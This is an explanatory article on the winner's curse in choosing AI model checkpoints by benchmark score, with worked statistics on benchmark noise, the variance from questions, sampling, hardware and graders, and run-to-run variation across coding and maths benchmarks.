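# The winner's curse when choosing AI model checkpoints by noisy benchmark scores

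## How checkpoints are scored and chosen, and why the best score misleads

The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest of several noisy measurements to overstate what it measures. In AI development, it appears whenever a team scores many versions of a model on the same test, keeps the one with the highest score, and treats that score as an accurate estimate of how good the version is. On average, the score is too high, even without cheating or marking errors. The highest-scoring version may still be the right one to keep.

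### Checkpoints, seeds, recipes and benchmarks

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts step by step as it processes text. Training a large model can take weeks or months, and the program regularly saves a copy of the weights, known as a checkpoint, partly to protect against hardware failure. Each checkpoint is a working model that the team can run and test, and the last one is not always the best.

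A training run depends partly on chance. It typically starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, and a number called the training seed fixes those random choices. Two runs that differ only in their training seed end with different weights and often somewhat different abilities. A model also usually picks its words partly at random during testing, and an evaluation seed can fix those picks. The data, the algorithm and the settings, which the team chooses deliberately, make up the recipe.

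A team that tries four recipes, trains each with three training seeds and keeps five late checkpoints from every run has 60 candidates to choose from. A candidate here is any checkpoint, seed or recipe in the comparison. The team normally compares candidates on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, contains 500 programming tasks, and a model passes or fails each one. Each candidate gets a percentage score, and the team picks the one with the highest.

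### A score is an estimate

The team wants to know how well a candidate would do on tasks of this kind in general, not just on those 500. This is the candidate's true ability, meaning the average score it would get over new questions of the same kind and new answers. The benchmark score is an estimate of that ability and, like an opinion poll, has a margin of error.

For a pass/fail benchmark the margin is easy to work out. Let p be the candidate's true ability, written as a proportion, and n the number of questions. Each mark is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, so a single mark has variance p(1 − p). If the questions are independent draws from one large supply, the average of n marks has a variance n times smaller. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true ability:

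standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 500, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The score falls within 2.2 points of the true ability about two times in three, and misses by more than 4.4 points about one time in twenty. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 benchmarks, two of which have only 50 questions each, giving a standard error of 7.1 points at p = 0.5. In practice p is unknown, so evaluators substitute the observed score.

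### Two models half a point apart

Xu and colleagues work through the smallest case of the winner's curse, a choice between two models with true abilities of 50.0% and 50.5%. Both models answer 500 questions, and the one with the higher score is selected. Ties are broken at random. The researchers simulated this selection 3,000 times.

The winning score averaged 51.51%, while the winning model's true ability averaged 50.28%, because the worse model won 43.4% of the time. The average inflation, which is the winner's observed score minus its true ability, was 1.23 points in the simulation. An exact calculation gives 1.246 points.

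So the average winning score is higher than the true ability of either model, and the inflation is about two and a half times the real gap between them. The worse model wins so often because both scores are noisy. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of its own, here about 3.2 points, and half a point of real superiority counts for little against that. (Real models tend to fail the same hard questions, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy than in this example.)

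Xu and colleagues then widen the gap to 10 points, 50% against 60%, and keep the 500 questions. The exact inflation falls to 0.0078 points, although each score is practically as noisy as before. The gap is now more than three times the standard error of the difference, so the better model scores higher nearly every time, even when its own score is unluckily low. The average winning score therefore includes these low scores as well as the high ones, and the errors nearly cancel. When the models were closer, an unluckily low score usually lost and so dropped out of the average.

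### Why the maximum is biased when no single score is

A score is unbiased if its errors average to zero over many repetitions. Every score in the example is unbiased, but the higher of two unbiased scores can be biased. Suppose two candidates have equal ability, and each score is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. The four possible combinations are equally likely. In three of them, at least one score is too high, so the higher score is 2 points too high. In the fourth, both scores are too low, so the higher score is 2 points too low. The average error of the higher score is (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4, or 1 point.

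Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms choose among the options in a randomised experiment, derive the general result from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of convex functions. The maximum is a convex function. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the two true abilities and E stands for the average over repetitions, then

E[ max(score₁, score₂) ] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂)

On average, the winning score is therefore at least as high as the best candidate's true ability. If the winner is worse than the best candidate, its score overstates its own ability by even more.

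The same score can be unbiased if a team named the checkpoint before testing it, but biased upward if the team reports it because it was the highest of sixty. The usual standard error does not correct for this bias, because it measures the scatter of one candidate's score and, as Xu and colleagues note, does not account for the sorting. Sorting affects the rest of the table too, so among candidates of equal ability, scores near the top are too high and scores near the bottom are too low.

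### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The idea dates from 1971, when Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, studied why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had paid so badly. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their argument. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each relies on its own experts, whose estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the most optimistic experts tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to have overestimated the oil. More rivals make this worse. The engineers wrote that someone who has beaten two or three other bidders may feel fine, but someone who has beaten 50 should feel ill.

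Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the milder form, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, but the company may still make a profit. The milder form is the one that applies to benchmarks, where there is no bid and only the estimate is wrong.

Studies disagree about how badly the oil companies did. Thaler reports one study of 1,223 Gulf leases in which 62% were dry and the average lease lost money. A second analysis of the same sales, with different assumptions about prices and interest, found that the firms made a profit, although 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. A rational bidder can foresee the curse and lower the bid to allow for it, but raw benchmark scores include no such adjustment.

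The winner's curse does not require an auction. J. Richard Harrison and James March argued in 1984, in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, that an organisation which picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even when it has no rivals. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name in decision analysis. It showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because of the selection itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviewed 55 papers on data-driven decisions published over the past decade in *Management Science*, the same journal that published Smith and Winkler's paper. All but two relied on an evaluation method that is open to the curse. Language model researchers took up the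 subject more recently. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scores better, and cites both Harrison and March and Smith and Winkler as its source.

### How much too high, and whether the choice was right

A team uses its table of scores to pick a candidate, and often also to state how good that candidate is. It can do the first well and the second badly. Berman and colleagues make the separation exact. Besides the inflation they define the regret, which is the true ability of the best candidate minus the true ability of the one chosen. Regret is zero whenever the choice was right, however misleading the score. The two quantities are connected by an identity:

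inflation = (winning score − true ability of the best candidate) + regret

In the example of the two models half a point apart, the winning score of 51.51% is 1.01 points above the better model's 50.5%, and the regret is 50.5 − 50.28, or 0.22 points. These add up to the 1.23 points of inflation. On average, a team that picks the higher-scoring model loses about a fifth of a point compared with always picking the better one, but it overestimates the chosen model by more than five times that amount.

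Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with equally spaced true values and the same standard error for every estimate. The numbers below come from their 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because an error in the original simulation made the inflation much too small (0.22 standard errors instead of 0.54 at a gap of 1.0). The third column converts the inflation into points for a 500-question benchmark and abilities near 50%.

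| Gap between neighbouring options (standard errors) | Average inflation (standard errors) | Average inflation (points, 500 questions) | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.7 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 98% |

In the top row the inflation is largest, but the choice does not matter because the three options are equally good. As the gap widens, a wrong pick loses more but becomes less likely. With a gap of 1.0, there is a 27% chance of losing at least 1.0 standard errors, so the average regret is at least 0.27 standard errors. With a gap of 3.0, mistakes are so rare that the same calculation gives only 0.06. The choice is riskiest at intermediate gaps, where the options differ enough to matter but too little for the scores to separate them reliably.

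Knowing that the top score contains luck doesn't give the team a reason to pick the second-place candidate. If all the candidates answered the same number of questions and the team knows nothing else about them, a sensible correction for luck pulls every score towards the common average by the same proportion. The ranking doesn't change, so the top scorer is still the best bet. Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues also recommended picking the option with the highest raw average to keep regret low, at every size of real difference they tried. This method uses all the data to find the best option and holds none back to estimate how good that option is.

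The argument weakens when the candidates have not been tested equally or are not equally well established. A candidate tested on 50 questions may outscore others tested on 500 by luck alone. Or one candidate may be a well-tried version already in use, and the rest untested changes to it. Hu and Tang show that, with independent noise, accepting any change that scores higher than the current version is the best rule only if the proposed changes are neutral on average. If most of them do harm, a change should have to beat the current version by a margin. The size of the winning score also matters to the decision when switching has a downside, because the team has to know whether the gain is large enough to outweigh it.

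### Leaked questions and training on the test

Benchmark scores can exceed true ability for other reasons, two of which are easy to confuse with the winner's curse. One is leakage, in which the text of a benchmark, perhaps with its answers, ends up in the training data, so a model can recall answers it could not have worked out. The other is training on the test, in which a developer goes further and uses the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, as practice material. Both change the model's weights and can raise its score even if it is the only candidate, whereas the winner's curse comes from choosing among two or more candidates and leaves their weights unchanged.

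These problems need different remedies. Keeping a benchmark private helps keep its questions out of the training data, but it does not reduce the effect of luck. Xu and colleagues point out that the bias remains even when a fixed set of uncontaminated models is tested only once on a private benchmark. Adding questions reduces this bias. By their approximation, quadrupling the number of questions halves the inflation of the top score when the models are closely matched. But if the added questions have also leaked, the score of a model that has memorised them remains just as far from its true ability. On average, a fresh set of questions will lower the score in all these cases, so a drop on a new test does not by itself identify the cause.

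## What makes a benchmark score vary

The standard error of 2.2 points on a 500-question benchmark reflects chance in both which questions the benchmark contains and how the model answers them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two using the law of total variance and measures each on real benchmarks.

### Splitting the variance

Let A be the mark, 0 or 1, that a model gets for one answer to one question. The question x comes at random from the supply of possible questions, and ε stands for the random picks the model makes while answering. Then

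Var(A) = Var_x( E_ε[A] ) + E_x[ Var_ε(A) ]

E_ε[A] is the model's chance of getting question x right, so Var_x(E_ε[A]) measures how much that chance varies from question to question. This question variance produces question noise, which Wang calls data noise. The other term is the variance of the marks over repeated tries at the same question, averaged over all questions. This answer variance produces answer noise, which Wang calls prediction noise.

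Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so its true ability is 60%. Each chance is 0.3 from the average, so the question variance is 0.3², or 0.09. The answer variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the hard ones, or 0.15 on average. The question and answer variances add up to 0.24, which equals p(1 − p) for p = 0.6. This sum is always p(1 − p) with pass/fail marks and one answer per question. The simple standard error therefore includes both kinds of noise, but it can't be used to separate them.

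The split matters when a team samples r answers to each question and averages the marks, because averaging divides only the answer variance by r:

variance of the score = ( question variance + answer variance / r ) / n

| Answers per question (r) | Question variance + answer variance / r | Standard error, 500 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 + 0.150 = 0.240 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.090 + 0.038 = 0.128 | 1.60 |
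| 16 | 0.090 + 0.009 = 0.099 | 1.41 |
| no limit | 0.090 | 1.34 |

Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 questions would give a standard error of 1.55 points, slightly lower than sampling four answers to each of 500 questions would, and would require half as many answers.

Miller (2024) set out this decomposition in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and recommended averaging the scores of several answers to each question. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives a question variance of 1/12 and an answer variance of 1/6. Averaging two answers per question cuts the total variance by a third and four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warned against treating all n × r answers as independent, since answers to the same question share its difficulty.

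Wang shows that averaging the spread of scores within each question gives a far more precise estimate of answer noise than repeating the whole evaluation a few times and taking the spread of the final scores. In a simulated case with 100 questions and five answers each, the variance of the estimate from repeated evaluations was about 500 times as large. To estimate question variance, an evaluator has to subtract the answer noise that remains when only a few answers per question are averaged. When Wang left out this correction on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with five answers per question, the estimated question variance of the difference between two models was off by about 70%.

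### Where the variation comes from

Answer noise arises because a language model draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random according to probabilities it has computed. A setting called temperature controls the draw, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. Miller advises against using temperature 0 to remove answer noise, because it can increase question noise. Suppose a model's chances of answering the questions in a true/false test correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Temperature 0 turns every chance above one half into a certain success and every chance below it into a certain failure. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Averaging repeated answers could have reduced the answer noise, but it can't reduce the question noise that replaced it. Wang saw a similar exchange when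 comparing models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Question noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

A finite question set adds noise to a score even if the model always gives the same answers. Suppose that model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right and model B gets 52. Repeating the test would give the same scores, but a different 100 questions could easily move either score by five, so B has no reliable lead. Wang makes an exception for tests where only the particular questions matter, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Grouped questions add more noise, because a model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

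The prompt's format and the program that extracts the answer from the model's text also affect the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four prompt wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. The effect is much larger when a model doesn't produce the format that the marking program expects. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) report that one model scored 4.35 out of 100 at locating objects, while a smaller model of the same family scored 83.88. They attribute the low score to a fault in the model's output format, not poor vision.

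Hardware and serving software can change a model's answers even at temperature 0. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, so a user's result can depend on how busy the server is. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change.

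Thinking Machines, an AI company, generated 1,000 texts about the physicist Richard Feynman from one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different versions. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company made the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how rounding effects change scores by testing four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a maths competition with only 30 problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in a 32-bit format. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only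 1 point. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines disputes this, but both found that batch size alters the answers. If a model samples its answers anyway, these rounding effects become part of the answer noise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they are similar in size across models, and negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1.

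When a benchmark has the model work as an agent that runs programs on a computer, the computer's limits also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six different limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 points higher without limits than under the strictest ones. Fewer tasks crashed, and with generous limits the agent could also use methods that need more memory or processing power. In one task, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis tools and run out of memory if the limit is tight, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version, uses Anthropic's method to set the limits for its tasks.

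When there is no answer key, another language model often acts as the grader. Messing had three such judges rate responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Asking the same judge again did little to reduce the variance. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found something similar. One judge's agreement with the correct verdicts varied by at most 0.6 points across temperatures, but fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a one-sentence instruction replaced a detailed marking scheme. The size of this effect was different with another judge and another model to assess, and on hard questions the effect could even reverse.

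Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from a single prompt or a single judge, because the same prompt and judge apply to all of them. In Messing's simulations, adding questions narrowed the usual 95% confidence interval but left this error in the average, so the interval missed the true value more often.

Unlike the sources of variation above, the training seed changes a model's true ability, so more testing measures the difference between two runs more precisely but doesn't remove it. Whether that difference counts as noise depends on what the team is choosing. A team choosing a model to release keeps the better run, including any ability it gained from a lucky seed. If the team is choosing a recipe for a later, larger run, it keeps only the recipe, so a lucky seed inflates the result just as lucky answers do.

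### Which errors can inflate the winner's score

Selection doesn't act on all this noise equally. Write the score of candidate k as

score_k = μ_k + c + d_k

where μ_k is its true ability, c is an error that all the candidates share, and d_k is an error of its own. Adding the same c to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the choice depends only on μ_k + d_k. The winner therefore tends to have a high d_k, but selection doesn't favour a high c, which was the same for the losers. A shared error can make the winning score badly wrong, but no more so than the other scores, and testing more candidates doesn't make it worse. The quantity that matters for the winner's curse is e, the standard deviation of the d_k.

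In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The resulting error was mostly shared by the agents tested. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958, where 1 means exactly the same order.

Most sources of variation have a shared part and a part that differs between candidates:

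| Source | Shared by all candidates | Differs between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Nothing, if each candidate samples its own | All of it |
| Question set | Questions that are unusually easy for everyone | Questions that happen to suit one candidate |
| Prompt and answer extraction | An instruction that confuses every candidate | A format that one candidate fails to follow |
| Hardware and serving | Limits that stop every candidate on the same tasks | Limits that stop only candidates with heavy methods |
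| Grader | General strictness | A liking for one candidate's style |
| Training seed, when choosing a recipe | Nothing, if the runs' random choices are independent | All of it |

### Comparing candidates question by question

For question noise, a team can measure how much is shared with a paired comparison. It takes the difference between the marks of candidates A and B on each question, and then the variance of those differences:

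Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the candidates tend to succeed on the same questions. Each candidate samples its own answers, so answer noise adds nothing to the covariance, which comes only from the questions. If both candidates have the same variance, the comparison removes a share of the noise equal to the correlation between their marks, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example has this correlation and states a reduction of one third, but the variances given there also lead to one half.)

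If two candidates both have the 90% and 30% chances of the earlier example, on the same questions, their covariance is the whole question variance, 0.09, so Var(A − B) is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.30. With 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 2.45 points, compared with 3.10 if the candidates had answered separate sets of questions. The remaining variance is all answer noise, so averaging 16 answers per question reduces the standard error to 0.61 points. With separate sets of questions, the same averaging would reduce it only to 1.99 points.

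The paired standard error also gives the value of e. If the candidates' own errors are independent and equally large, the difference between two candidates' scores has variance 2e², so e is the paired standard error divided by √2. With one answer per question, e is 1.73 points in this example, less than the 2.19-point standard error of a single score, because all the candidates answer the same questions. The paired calculation measures this reduction but doesn't change the scores, so the same candidate wins with the same inflation. Xu and colleagues' method for correcting leaderboard scores allows for any correlation between models' scores on the same task.

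### Noise between real models

Wang applied paired comparison to every pair of models for which question-by-question results were available, more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks and settings. Among models with similar scores, the noise on most benchmarks depended on little besides accuracy, and followed a rule of thumb:

Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p)

The standard error of the difference between two models is therefore about the same as the simple standard error of one model's score. For two models near 50% on 500 questions, this difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 3.2 points if their scores were independent, and e is about 1.6 points.

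Wang explains the rule by assuming that similar models have the same chance of success on each question, and that these chances follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most of them close to 0 or 1. Half of the variance of one model's marks is then question variance and half answer variance. In the difference between two models, the question variance cancels and the two answer variances add up to p(1 − p). The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing, and the noise is then closer to that of independent models. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of scoring.

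Wang also found that, when comparing two models, answer noise is usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, where about 1,000 answers to each question were available, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers. Averaging over several answers to each question can therefore reduce the noise substantially. For two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated that an unpaired test at the usual 5% level can detect a difference of at least about 11 points. A paired test can detect 8 points, and a paired test with averaged answers can detect 2 to 4.

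The imbalance is even greater between closely related candidates. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, testing both on SWE-bench Verified at many points during training. The standard error from the questions was about one sixth of that from the answers, so question noise made up less than 3% of the variance of the difference. For candidates this similar, nearly all the noise that can affect which one is chosen comes from the answers, and a team can remove most of it by sampling more answers to the same 500 tasks. When candidates are less similar, question noise can differ more between them, so the team also needs more questions.

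### What a smooth training curve leaves out

Developers often plot a model's score against the number of training steps and judge the noise by how much the curve fluctuates. Wang warns that this is invalid in theory. Every point on the curve uses the same questions, so the fluctuations reflect answer noise and small changes in the weights, but not question noise. If the answers were deterministic and training had settled, the curve would be perfectly smooth even on a benchmark with 20 questions.

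Repeated tests of one model with different evaluation seeds also don't measure question noise, the variation that comes from the choice of items. Bhat and colleagues ran a model three times at temperature 0 on a task that asks whether an event took place in a video, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.31 points. But the task has only 163 items, and the 95% confidence interval reflecting the choice of items was about ±7.6 points, a standard error of nearly 4.

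A training curve is still valid evidence when answer noise is much larger than question noise in the comparison being made, as it was for the two SWE-bench runs. Run B's curve was above run A's throughout. Wang checked this lead with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. When each run got its own draws, A often came out ahead, so B's lead seemed meaningless. When both runs got the same draws, B's lead was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 after averaging each question's marks over five consecutive checkpoints. The curves had correctly shown B ahead, but the question-by-question results were needed to establish that question noise was small enough to ignore.

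## How much scores change from run to run on benchmarks in use

The most direct way to measure answer noise, along with some hardware effects, is to test one unchanged model several times and take the standard deviation of its scores. This standard deviation is a rough minimum for e, the noise that can decide which candidate wins, because e also includes question noise.

### Mathematics tests with 30 or 40 questions

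Developers often compare reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and AMC 2023, which has 40 easier ones. One extra correct answer adds 3.3 points to an AIME score and 2.5 points to an AMC score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights on both tests, with 20 evaluation seeds per model. They put the standard deviations across seeds at 5 to 15 points.

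The 15 points are best read as a range, the distance between a low run and a high one, because they are too large for a standard deviation. With 30 independent pass/fail questions, the standard deviation √( p(1 − p) / 30 ) is at most 9.1 points, at p = 0.5, and with 40 questions it is at most 7.9. Repeated runs normally vary less than that because the questions stay the same. A later table by Hochlehnert and colleagues, from ten evaluation seeds per model, gives standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points for these nine models on AIME 2024 and 2.7 to 5.7 points on AMC 2023. Twenty runs typically span about 3.7 standard deviations, so a range of 15 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.

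Even correct figures for the variation between runs leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. The full standard error of a single score at that level is 9.1 points. Variances add, so the choice of questions contributes √(9.1² − 6.3²), or 6.6 points, which averaging over more runs would not reduce.

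Some published gains disappeared on retesting. The developers of Open-RS trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model further and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested each model ten times, the starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Each of these leads is smaller than its standard error. DeepScaleR, which other developers trained from the same starting model, averaged 37.0%, a lead of about three standard errors. Sampling luck probably doesn't explain all of Open-RS's lost gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues list its original scores as averages of 32 answers per question, which would leave only about 1 point of noise from sampling answers. Differences in how the developers ran the tests are a likelier cause.

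Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters with different processors and memory. Average AIME 2024 scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model. These gaps probably overstate the effect of the hardware, because an average over ten runs still has a standard error of about 2 points. Even on identical machines, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by 4 to 5 points.

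Averaging more answers per question removes most of the answer noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 7-billion-weight reasoning model from the chip company NVIDIA, gives standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points when averaging 16 answers per question, 1.2 points for 32 and 0.7 for 64. Multiplying these by √16, √32 and √64 gives the noise of a single run as 7.2, 6.8 and 5.6 points. The three results would be equal if the standard deviations were exact, so the evidence allows no more precision than "about 6 to 7 points", which is close to the 6.3 points for DeepSeek's model of the same size.

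Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small. Averaging ten runs would reduce a run-to-run variation of 6.5 points to about 2. Developers of the published models they surveyed based their AIME scores on between 1 and 64 answers per question.

### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

Agents take many steps to finish a task, and a small difference early on can change everything that follows. But much of this luck averages out over the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on this benchmark, each in two scaffolds (the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results) and at two temperatures, the model's usual setting and 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations produced 60,000 trajectories, each the complete record of one attempt at one task.

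The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the lowest and highest of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. For example, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, with individual runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who published the best of those ten runs would overstate the average by 2.5 points. The gap grows with the number of runs (ten runs typically span about three standard deviations), so the standard deviation is safer for comparing studies.

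Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the measured variation between runs. In four of the six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 than at the usual setting, and in the other two it was the same. The increases may be chance, because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 in one scaffold and 15 points lower in the other.

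Bjarnason and colleagues traced how two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 diverged on a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical. At the next token, the wording of the model's reasoning changed slightly, which led to different first commands. In one run, the model searched a single file, then inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched a whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task.

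### Unstable tasks

A task contributes answer noise only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails. DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks per run in one scaffold. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time, so its results varied on 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, had results that varied on 27% of tasks in its better scaffold. The standard deviation of its score was 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 for DeepSWE-preview.

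*AgentLens* (2026) repeated one evaluation of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, because it combines passes and failures with graded judgements of quality. The gaps between models may also be smaller on such a scale, so a low standard deviation doesn't mean the test is better at telling models apart.

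Stronger models can have very few unstable tasks. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times, at its low reasoning setting, on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard. The average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Astra got the same score in every run on 48 of the 50 tasks. All the variation came from one run, in which it failed two tasks that it completed in the other four. Those four runs each scored 91.6%, and the run with the two failures scored 4 points lower.

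A score can be imprecise even when repeated runs agree this closely. Aggarwal and colleagues picked the 50 tasks to represent a set of 295, choosing them so that nine models' results would be similar on both sets. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, picked tasks using the others and estimated the missing model's full score. The average error was 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but more than 4 points with 49 or 51. Each task is also worth 2 points, so Astra's score rose by the equivalent of one task, from 89.6% at its medium and high reasoning settings to 91.6% at the highest.

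### How much the noise differs between tests

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two evaluations of one checkpoint on a series of agent benchmarks. The two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most of them, but by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with 50 tasks. An 11-point difference is not extraordinary with 50 pass/fail tasks, because the difference between two runs can have a standard deviation of up to 10 points.

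*AgentSWE* (2026) reports the largest variation. Repeated evaluations of one unchanged agent had standard deviations of 4.5 points on τ³, 7.8 on OSWorld, 10.4 on BrowseComp, 14.5 on TerminalBench and 20.8 on PinchBench. By the binomial formula, independent pass/fail tasks can produce a standard deviation of 14.5 points only if there are at most 11 of them, and 20.8 points only if there are at most 5. Each figure comes from only four or five evaluations and could be well off. If the figures are roughly right, either the evaluations used very few tasks or many tasks failed together in the same run. The OSWorld figure is more than four times the one for Astra, so it is hard to estimate a benchmark's noise without knowing the agent and the number of tasks.

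Run-to-run variation also differs between models on the same tasks. In three trials of each model, *Claw-Eval* (2026) found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on general tasks and higher values on conversations with a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had standard deviations of 0.6 points or less, while Nemotron-3-Super had standard deviations of 4.8 or more. Three trials give only a rough estimate, but a difference this large would matter for selection because, among many candidates of similar ability, those with more variable scores produce more of the very high scores and are chosen disproportionately often.

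Noise of a few points need not change a ranking if the real gaps are wide. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times on tasks that involve making software run faster, and the standard deviations of the agents' scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points. Hy4-Preview came first in every round, and only agents with similar averages swapped places. But Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, so a team that saw only the last round would have picked the right agent and overestimated its average score by more than 4 points.

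### Fifty-two runs of one coding task

A company testing an agent on its own problem may have only one task to judge it by. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late and asked them to improve it. They tested three agents with two models each and ran each pairing 52 times. They scored each finished program on a million flights the agents had never seen, using AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

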